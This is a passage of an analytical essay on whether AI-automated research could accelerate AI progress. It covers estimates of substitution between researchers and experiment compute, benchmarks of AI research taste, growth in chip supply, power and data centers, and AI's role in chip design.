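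Their first specification measures research compute in raw calculations and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By this estimate, labor can replace compute easily enough that no ceiling exists. Their second specification measures how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

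The same spending supports both results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose that calculations become ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment of the largest size then costs ten times as much as before. If the company moves money from wages to compute, it may be replacing researchers with compute because compute has become cheap, or it may be paying more for experiments that its researchers cannot do without. Which interpretation is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs.

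The opposite results held under most changes to the sample. With DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. However, a different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling, although at 0.89 the ceiling is high.

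The data are also weak. The employee counts combine researchers with other staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But the 90% estimate for the same company and year implies that research used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

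A constant error in that ratio would not bias the elasticity, but a changing ratio could. The assumption matters most for the second specification, because there it makes the number of large experiments constant by construction. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the very close fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. Both later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls the findings inconclusive.

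### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Davidson doubts that estimates of how easily labor can replace capital in other industries apply well to AI research. Economists usually measure this where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster too. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

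The limit may also weaken if researchers have time to reorganize. Estimates over longer periods tend to show easier substitution between inputs, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is abundant. A factory might need decades for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They could also choose the kinds of progress that need the least compute, such as better data or better software tools around a model, so a shortage of experiments would stop them only if it blocked every way of making progress.

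Davidson also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. After talking with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, he finds a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He infers this range from a guess about a speed that nobody has observed, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe in a lower ceiling.

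Davidson expects the choice between −0.2 and 0 to make little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the formula implies that it matters sooner. With a thousand times the labor, progress is 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that developers could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

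### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

If useful experiments had to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would be closer to the truth. Davidson replies that researchers might learn enough from much smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But if that fraction stays fixed, it only raises the starting number of experiments and does not change whether progress accelerates. To escape the limit this way, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller fractions.

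The field's history partly supports the reply. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size. Davidson argues that software progress would have slowed if these experiments were a true bottleneck. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a milder limit, because the leading companies' staff was growing two- to threefold a year, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

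Even if small experiments are informative, the discoveries they produce may need large computers to be useful. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which AI capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Better algorithms then add no capability until the company gets more compute. The appendix also offers a more hopeful explanation for why past discoveries worked best at large scale, which is that developers expected their computers to grow and so had little reason to look for methods that suited a fixed amount of compute.

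Another reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that past algorithmic improvements made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Doubling both inputs doubles the output of the two-input function whatever the value of ρ, so the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

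This reply holds only if the experiments worth running use models of a fixed capability. More efficient algorithms also make the models from the largest training runs more capable. If researchers must test their ideas on models nearly as capable as those, they can run no more tests than before. The two kinds of efficiency might also improve at different rates. Suppose that each 1% gain in software efficiency lets a company run only 0.5% more useful experiments. With an elasticity below one, experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, and r would have to be above 2.

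AI researchers could also choose better experiments. People in the field call this skill research taste, and *TastyBench* describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency, since a team that picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests that an AI with enough taste would need no new experiments, because it could infer the next design from old results. If each doubling of taste also took less time than the one before, taste alone could make research accelerate.

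*Research is exploration* argues the opposite, that taste itself comes from experiments. Researchers learn which tests are informative by seeing many results, directly or through other people's accounts. That knowledge loses value as the field reaches problems where old patterns no longer hold, so researchers need a steady supply of new experiments. In *You can't skip exploration*, research output depends on the number of experiments, the insight gained from each and the quality of researchers' choices. Better taste improves the choices but does not remove the need for experiments. On this account, the disagreement is about how well taste transfers to new problems, which researchers can partly measure.

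### Measuring how well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a person or AI system designs experiments for a given problem and interprets the results, which is one part of research taste. The test has eight open-ended tasks in AI development. In an example task that was published but not used, the goal is to choose the best 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text for a small model from a pool of about 5 billion. The person or AI system taking the test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiment. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

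Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If an AI reaches a given score in 20 hours and the best human attempt took 40, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

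In the production function, better choices have the same effect as more experiment compute. Replacing the best human experts with an AI whose multiplier is 2.3 would raise a ceiling of 32 to about 74 without more chips, and the ceiling would keep rising if taste kept improving. The objection assumes that K stays fixed when the number of chips does, but TasteVal is direct evidence that the useful part of K can grow.

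The final scores are less impressive. After the full 40 hours, Opus 5.5's improvement over a weak starting solution was only 14% larger than that of the best experts. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. The pattern would look similar if better researchers reached the available results sooner but could not get much further with the same compute. It does not prove that such a ceiling exists, because task scores need not rise in proportion to research progress.

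Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a nearly direct test of substitution. They varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 thought while keeping the limit on experiments at 40 hours. Its multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Making it keep thinking between experiments raised its compute efficiency by a further 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the interval for the efficiency gain includes zero. More thinking therefore replaced some computing time, but the experiment covers too small a range to show whether the gains would continue with a thousand times as much thinking.

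In a separate analysis, Jaffe and Sherburn cut off the runs early to see how the results depended on the amount of compute. The multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cutoff from 10 to 40 hours, which suggests that the advantage does not depend on a large budget. But the participants had planned for 40 hours and might have made different choices with only 10. Jaffe and Sherburn did not combine different amounts of thinking with different experiment budgets, which would have been a better test of how well one replaces the other.

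They also tested whether AI could replace some experiments by predicting their results. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the last score will repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Models therefore seem unlikely to have good enough taste to replace most experiments soon, even on small problems of a familiar kind.

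TasteVal cannot settle whether small experiments are enough for progress at the largest scale, because all of its experiments are small. Its split between compute and labor costs also differs from that of a leading AI company. At the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, 40 hours of chip time costs $100, about 1% of the $9,123 average cost of an expert's run. Researchers with plenty of compute relative to labor may have more room to save compute than researchers who already treat it as scarce.

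The tasks also leave out some of the hardest parts of research. Each has a clear score that took about ten minutes or less to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions they examined contained a component that was new to the literature. The AI systems also did not choose which problems to work on, a skill that is hard to measure. Anthropic built a test of a related skill, judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, from 92 pairs that experienced researchers had compared. It estimates that other human researchers agree with the test's answers about 77% of the time.

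### Would better taste be enough?

Improvements in research taste could still matter a great deal for the software loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, raised research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers report productivity gains that imply about 9% per point, which is probably an overestimate. This calculation leaves out research taste.

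Jaffe and Sherburn also account for research taste. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index, or grown about 15% per point. They find that if taste at the largest companies improves at the same rate and AI does all the research, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range for the other inputs. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

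These calculations use each input's current importance, which would change if labor and experiments were complements. As AI labor became abundant, almost all the value of further gains would come from getting more out of experiments. The loop would then depend on taste alone, which contributes 15.1% per point against a threshold of 15.4%. The two numbers are too close to distinguish, because uncertainty in the doubling rate puts the contribution anywhere from about 8% to 22%. If taste improved more slowly in large-scale research than on TasteVal's tasks, the loop would fade.

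A trial that varied labor and experiment compute separately would be more informative than company accounts or a single benchmark. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still listed data from such a trial as missing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that AI coding agents scored higher in runs that used more compute. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself. But the agents decided how much compute to use, so the correlation may reflect agents continuing searches that were already going well.

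In the proposed trial, a company would randomly assign different amounts of research labor and experiment compute to its teams. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Their answers would be guesses, and a doubling is much smaller than the thousandfold increase in labor that full automation could bring.

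## How fast can compute grow while people still build the factories and power plants?

People are adding chips so quickly that AI research labor would grow fast even if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself. How far this growth can go depends on how long companies can keep building at the current pace and how much software improvements multiply what they build.

### The stock of AI chips

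Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the output of one H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) puts the world's stock at 20.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of March 2026. If the stock has since grown 2.5-fold a year, it reached about 38 million by early December. These totals count all chips sold, including some that do not yet have a data center to house them and some that have already worn out.

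The growth rate of compute depends on whether one measures the total stock or what companies add to it. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that quarterly chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A stock that starts small grows faster than its additions for a while, then settles at the same rate. The nine-month doubling is therefore the better guide to the next few years, and it is close to the ten-month doubling that Trammell and Korinek report for the past six years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may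 reflect a lull between chip generations.

Counting only the calculations chips can perform may understate how many AI workers they can run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. How fast a chip runs a large model also depends on how quickly it can read its memory, which has improved in newer chips too. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the difference will last.

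The leading developers are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It also reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the growth in AI research labor also comes from moving compute between uses. OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently doubled about every month. No stock of chips grows that fast, so this pace can last only until agents use most of the compute the company is willing to give them. Similarly, a developer can outgrow the industry only while its share of the world's chips can still rise.

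### Better chips, more chips and more money

New compute grows when buyers get more for each dollar or spend more dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If new compute grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.68, each year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 56% of the growth and better performance per dollar for 44%.

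The yearly figures in the table vary more. They come from adding up Epoch AI's quarterly spending estimates, in 2025 dollars, and multiplying the growth in yearly spending by the growth in performance per dollar.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
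| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

Spending drove most of the growth in 2024. In 2025, buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and better value contributed more than extra money. (Epoch AI elsewhere puts the growth in newly installed compute in 2025 at 2.7-fold, using a different measure of performance.)

Spending can rise faster than the number of chips, because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Shipments from Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, show more directly how much growth comes from more chips and how much from better ones. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while the compute it shipped doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents. On a logarithmic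 scale, about 70% of that growth in compute came from shipping more chips, and the rest came from better chips.

Performance per dollar also depends on profit margins. Google's best chip in the data gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit. If competition reduced Nvidia's margin, buyers would get more compute for their money, but the gain would not recur.

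The growth in spending cannot continue indefinitely, because it comes almost entirely from a rising share of the world's income. The $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025 was about 0.17% of a world output of roughly $115 trillion. If chip spending kept rising 68% a year while the world economy grew 3%, chips would take up a tenth of world output in a little over eight years and all of it in about 13. These figures leave out the cost of buildings and power plants.

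Financing will probably become difficult much earlier. If the trend in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* continues, the big cloud companies' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors to keep building. They may succeed if AI earns enough, but the share of income that goes to chips still has to level off eventually.

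If spending on compute grew only as fast as the economy and chips kept improving at the recent rate, new compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every 20 months instead of every nine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses trends of the past decade to attribute a factor of 1.5 a year to better hardware, 2.5 to investment and 3 to more efficient algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. Automating research might also raise the hardware factor, since better hardware is a product of research.

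### From an order to a running chip

Turning money into compute takes a long series of physical steps. First come lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the finest circuits. A chipmaker then needs a factory with extremely clean air and many other specialized machines. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. At a similar pace, a factory begun today would add little compute before 2030. Until then, most growth has to come from factories that already exist or are under construction, and from better chips made in them.

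A single chip designer can grow faster than this by winning a larger share of the factories' output, so Broadcom's rapid growth in one quarter does not show that the whole industry could grow as fast.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. Manufacturers join the two on a common base in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging limits the number of finished chips, because none of these can replace another. Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, is mainly short of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. The performance of each chip would then become a bigger constraint. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in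 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

Data centers take less time to build than chip factories. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives an average of 2.1 years for sites that use about a gigawatt, roughly as much power as a million American homes. Smaller sites are not necessarily much faster. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running in June 2025. Buildings there have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the outer shell to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Installing the computers takes much less time. Epoch AI allows three months for installation in one finished building, and assumes four months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Chips can therefore start work soon after delivery if the building is ready, but a company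 that waits for its chips before starting construction loses about two years.

The building also needs electricity. A developer can connect to the grid, which may require new power lines and power plants, or generate its own power. SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, chose to generate its own at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi to power the site quickly, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's own generating capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts and reports that many other companies have since pursued similar projects. Turbines also have to be manufactured, so this option could become slower as more developers use it.

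Power would become a much larger problem if compute kept growing at its current rate. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. If every site were that efficient, the world's stock of AI chips in March 2026 would have needed about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, so compute per watt has risen about 43% a year. At that rate of improvement, growing compute 2.5-fold a year would require about 75% more power each year. Within ten years, AI chips would need as much electricity as the world generates now, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts.

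For now, the supply of finished chips is probably the main constraint on compute growth worldwide. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Strong demand alone doesn't show whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. But developers have found a quick, if expensive, way around slow grid connections, and nobody has found one around a shortage of advanced chip factories. Power or construction may still be the tighter limit in some places.

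Because construction takes two years, most of the gigawatt sites that will open by mid-2028 must already be under way or about to start, which makes near-term growth partly predictable. The largest one that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts in August 2026, so the capacity of the largest site would double about every 17 months between these dates, compared with every ten months recently. Total compute could still grow at the old pace if companies built more sites instead of larger ones. Epoch AI's data cover only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a larger project may be missing.

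### A site with plenty of power and too few chips

China's experience helps separate the effect of power from that of chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's huge expansion of electricity supply as its main strength in competing with the United States. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and company documents to estimate how much compute Huawei has at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The table compares Horinger with Colossus 2 as of August 2026.

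| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |
| Output of the main chips, in H100 equivalents | 0.76 | about 2.5 |

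Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. The 90% interval for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, and the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 5%.

Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, which together account for the 14-fold gap in compute. Power is the larger factor, but Huawei would need more chips as well as more electricity to close the gap. To fill a site with as much power as Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency, it would need about 590,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, almost two thirds of the 907,000 it had sold by the end of March 2026. To match Colossus 2's compute at that efficiency, it would need about 1.5 million chips and 2.3 gigawatts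 of power.

Abundant electricity can therefore make up for inefficient chips, at a cost, but not for a shortage of chips. One pair of sites is limited evidence for comparing countries, but the national figures are consistent with this. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's power supply could become a greater advantage if its production of chips and memory catches up.

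### When software multiplies the growth of compute

In an earlier example, people expanded compute by 40% a year, r was 0.5, and growth in research labor settled at 80% a year. The general rule below is an original calculation from the standard idea production equation, not a published forecast. It assumes that AI does all the research, that a constant share of compute runs AI researchers, and that a shortage of experiments never slows them.

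Let g be the growth rate of compute. Software can improve at a steady rate only if growth in research labor exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which requires software efficiency to grow r times as fast as research labor. Research labor in turn grows at the sum of the compute and software rates:

growth of research labor = g + r × growth of research labor

Solving for the growth of research labor gives

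growth of research labor = g / (1 − r)

The formula adds up a series of smaller and smaller effects. A 1% increase in compute adds 1% to research labor, which eventually raises software efficiency by r%. That adds another r% to research labor, which raises software efficiency by another r²%, and so on. In total, research labor grows by 2% if r is 0.5 and by 5% if r is 0.8. Trammell and Korinek derive the same kind of multiplier for an economy in which machines do all the work but land is fixed. If land's share of income is 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as technology.

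If compute doubles every ten months, it grows about 2.3-fold a year. Research labor would then double every five months (5.3-fold a year) if r is 0.5, or every two months (64-fold a year) if r is 0.8. The table also includes a slower case in which compute doubles every 20 months, which is roughly the rate if the share of spending stopped rising.

| r | Compute doubles every 10 months | Compute doubles every 20 months | Every 10 months, with experiments as the bottleneck |
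|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 8 months | 16 months | 8.3 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 6.7 months |
| 0.8 | 2 months | 4 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.9 | 1 month | 2 months | 5.3 months |

*The entries are the doubling times of research labor.*

The last column drops the assumption about experiments. It assumes instead that labor substitutes so poorly for experiments that experiments alone set the pace of research, and that better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs. The research input then grows only at g, software efficiency grows at r × g, and research labor grows at (1 + r) × g. With r at 0.8, the multiplier falls from 5 to 1.8. Software still adds to the growth of research labor, but the extra labor no longer speeds up software progress. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as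 the compute needed to run AI researchers, the original formula applies again.

The result is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the doubling time of research labor, but the estimates discussed earlier are too imprecise to distinguish these two values. When r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because research labor never settles at a steady growth rate.

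Continued growth in compute may also make a high r more plausible, since much of Eth and Davidson's reduction for fixed hardware would be unnecessary. But if some of the historical return to research came from growing compute, it is unclear how much of a high r would carry over to AI researchers.

Software progress also takes time to settle at its steady rate. If λ is 0.6 and compute doubles every ten months, the gap between the actual rate and the steady rate halves about every 17 months once the gap is small. Full automation would begin with a large jump in research labor, so software might at first improve much faster than the formula implies, then slow toward the steady rate. The table therefore describes the years after the jump.

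### If the build-out slows

AI research labor can grow faster than compute, contrary to what some people argue, unless software efficiency has reached its limit or developers spend every gain on larger models that do no more research per chip. But if r is below 1, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the long-run growth rate of research labor. People who build factories and power plants would then control how fast automated research could expand, even if they did none of the research.

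A complete halt to chip production would have a more gradual effect. Suppose compute has been doubling every ten months for long enough that research labor is growing at a steady rate, and then the stock of chips stops growing. With λ at 0.6 and r at 0.5, research labor had been growing 5.3-fold a year. It would still roughly double in the first year after the halt, then grow by about 60% in the second year and about 30% in the fifth. With r at 0.8, yearly growth would fall from 64-fold to about 15-fold in the first year and 7-fold in the second. Growth fades in both cases, but with r at 0.8 research labor would still become about 100 times as large in the two years after the halt.

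The real slowdown would probably be sharper. These figures keep r constant, but r is probably lower on a fixed stock of chips, and experiment compute would stop growing too. But compute would keep growing for a while after a sudden fall in investment, because companies would still have partly built data centers to finish and chips on order. Research labor could therefore keep growing quickly for the first year or two, whether or not the software loop sustained itself.

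## Would automating chip design be enough?

Compute can also grow when each chip does more. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the chip industry's research and design, while people still run the factories and build any new ones. Forethought notes that better manufacturing methods could also let the same factories make more chips.

If chip designs kept improving but no new factories were built, the existing factories would add the same number of chips each year. That would be a shrinking percentage of the stock, so in the long run compute would grow only as fast as new chips improved. Growth would be faster at first. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, another year of production at today's rate would increase it 1.9-fold even without better chips. If a design twice as good replaced the current ones after four months, compute would grow 2.5-fold over the year, matching the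 recent pace. Without a further improvement, growth would drop to about 1.7-fold in the second year. Growth therefore depends heavily on how soon each improvement reaches working chips.

### From a better design to a better chip

A chip factory forms circuits on a silicon disc, or wafer, through a long sequence of steps called a process. Some improvements use the existing process, some change it, and some replace the machines that carry it out.

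| Improvement | New plant needed | Delay once the research is done |
|---|---|---|
| Better layout or architecture on an existing process | None | Weeks to start production, three to five months to make the first chips, about a year to match the existing stock |
| A changed process in an existing factory | Some new or refitted equipment | Months to introduce the change, then the same production time |
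| A new process that needs new machines | New machines and often new factories | Years |

Most of these delays are Forethought's rough estimates. The production time comes from *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), which cites 2021 industry figures of about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, belongs in the first row. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom to run AI models, and TSMC makes it with an existing 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip does more AI work per unit of power than existing hardware, and this gain required no new factory.

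AI has helped with the second kind of improvement too, though the effect on output looks small so far. Wang cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys that they sped up some of the calculations used to make masks, the stencils for printing circuits, by 40 to 60 times. Faster calculations do not move wafers through the factory any faster. An industry analysis from 2026 links AI in factory operations to 3–5% more output from equipment in selected uses.

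The third row is the main objection to treating chip technology as a loop that needs no construction. Better lithography usually requires a new machine, which ASML has to build and a chipmaker has to install, often in a new factory, before it can print chips. Forethought gives the whole loop a delay of "many months" but acknowledges in an appendix that ASML's improvements take longer than new chip designs. It replies that the quickest parts will be automated first and will then help speed up the slower ones, and that the slowest part, basic materials science, contributes little to progress. The point about materials science does not apply to lithography, because Forethought counts ASML's research among the larger drivers of progress.

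### What AI does in chip design now

Researchers have used AI for chip layout for years. Google's AlphaChip, published in 2021, used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) to place the large blocks of a circuit, and Google used its layouts in its own AI chips. Outside researchers who rebuilt the method found that older algorithms and commercial tools often did as well or better. Google's team replied that the critics had used much less computing power and had skipped training on earlier chips, which the method relies on. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of automated chip design, lists AlphaChip alongside newer systems that write circuit descriptions and operate design software. AlphaChip's creators have since founded a company called Ricursive, which was worth $4 billion after an early funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

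AlphaChip handled one step of chip design, but newer agents attempt the whole process. The startup Verkor gave its agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours without human help. It wrote the circuit description, tested it against a reference simulator, found its own bugs and revised the design when signals arrived too late. The processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target of 1.6, and perform about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and the layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometer process.

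Two months later, a new version of the agent spent 80 hours designing a more complex circuit, which speeds up part of running a language model. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the agent a published algorithm and a page of instructions, and it chose the architecture and fitted the design to a reprogrammable chip. A shortage of simulation servers limited the full-model test to a context of 64 tokens, far less text than such a circuit would handle in use.

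The team still thinks experienced architects must guide the agent. In the first project, the agent sometimes made poor design choices that it recognized only after seeing the timing results. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, which is not how hardware works. It also needed precise goals, and without an explicit limit on clock cycles per instruction it sometimes produced a much slower processor. The team, whose company builds the product, forecasts that expert groups using such agents will finish the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36.

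Jalapeño is a better test because it is a large commercial chip. The companies say it reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Jon Peddie Research estimates roughly 16 months, which would still be unusually fast for a first chip. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its earlier models had helped engineers design the chip and get it working, and that newer ones were helping to optimize and program it. It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. When the companies announced the chip, Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how much they had used AI. SemiAnalysis, which tested Jalapeño, accepts that AI is accelerating chip design but also credits heavy spending, practical design choices and a very strong team.

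OpenAI's models can also improve circuits that experts have already worked on. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes improvements to Jalapeño's computing blocks, open processor designs and AMD's hardware. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the AMD result, a 14% gain in a combined measure of power, performance and area. If all of this gain became performance per dollar, it would equal about four months of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year. This is useful, but a self-sustaining loop would need such gains repeatedly.

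The use of AI agents is spreading through the chip industry. Nvidia uses them in its own chip engineering (Burt, 2026, *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*). Synopsys plans to make a platform with seven specialized design agents generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). But full automation still looks some way off. In October 2026, Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released a deliberately difficult test of chip design, and the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% (The Information, *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*).

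Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from senior engineers to junior ones inside chip companies, so AI developers have little of it to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea can require a physical experiment.

### Why faster design tools shorten projects by less

Companies that sell design tools report speed-ups of 10 to 50 times, but Wang points out that these cover only selected tasks. Cadence, another maker of design software, reports that one round of checking a circuit description fell from five weeks to less than a day. A chip project also includes physical checks, manufacturing and tests of the finished silicon.

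Wang illustrates the effect with a hypothetical project in which manufacturing takes 20% of the time and testing the finished chips takes 10%. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only about 3.3 times as fast. Wang's scenarios for roughly 2027 to 2031 give smaller speed-ups, about 1.5 times in the central one and 2 times in the most optimistic. The inputs are assumptions, so these figures show how the delays combine and are not forecasts.

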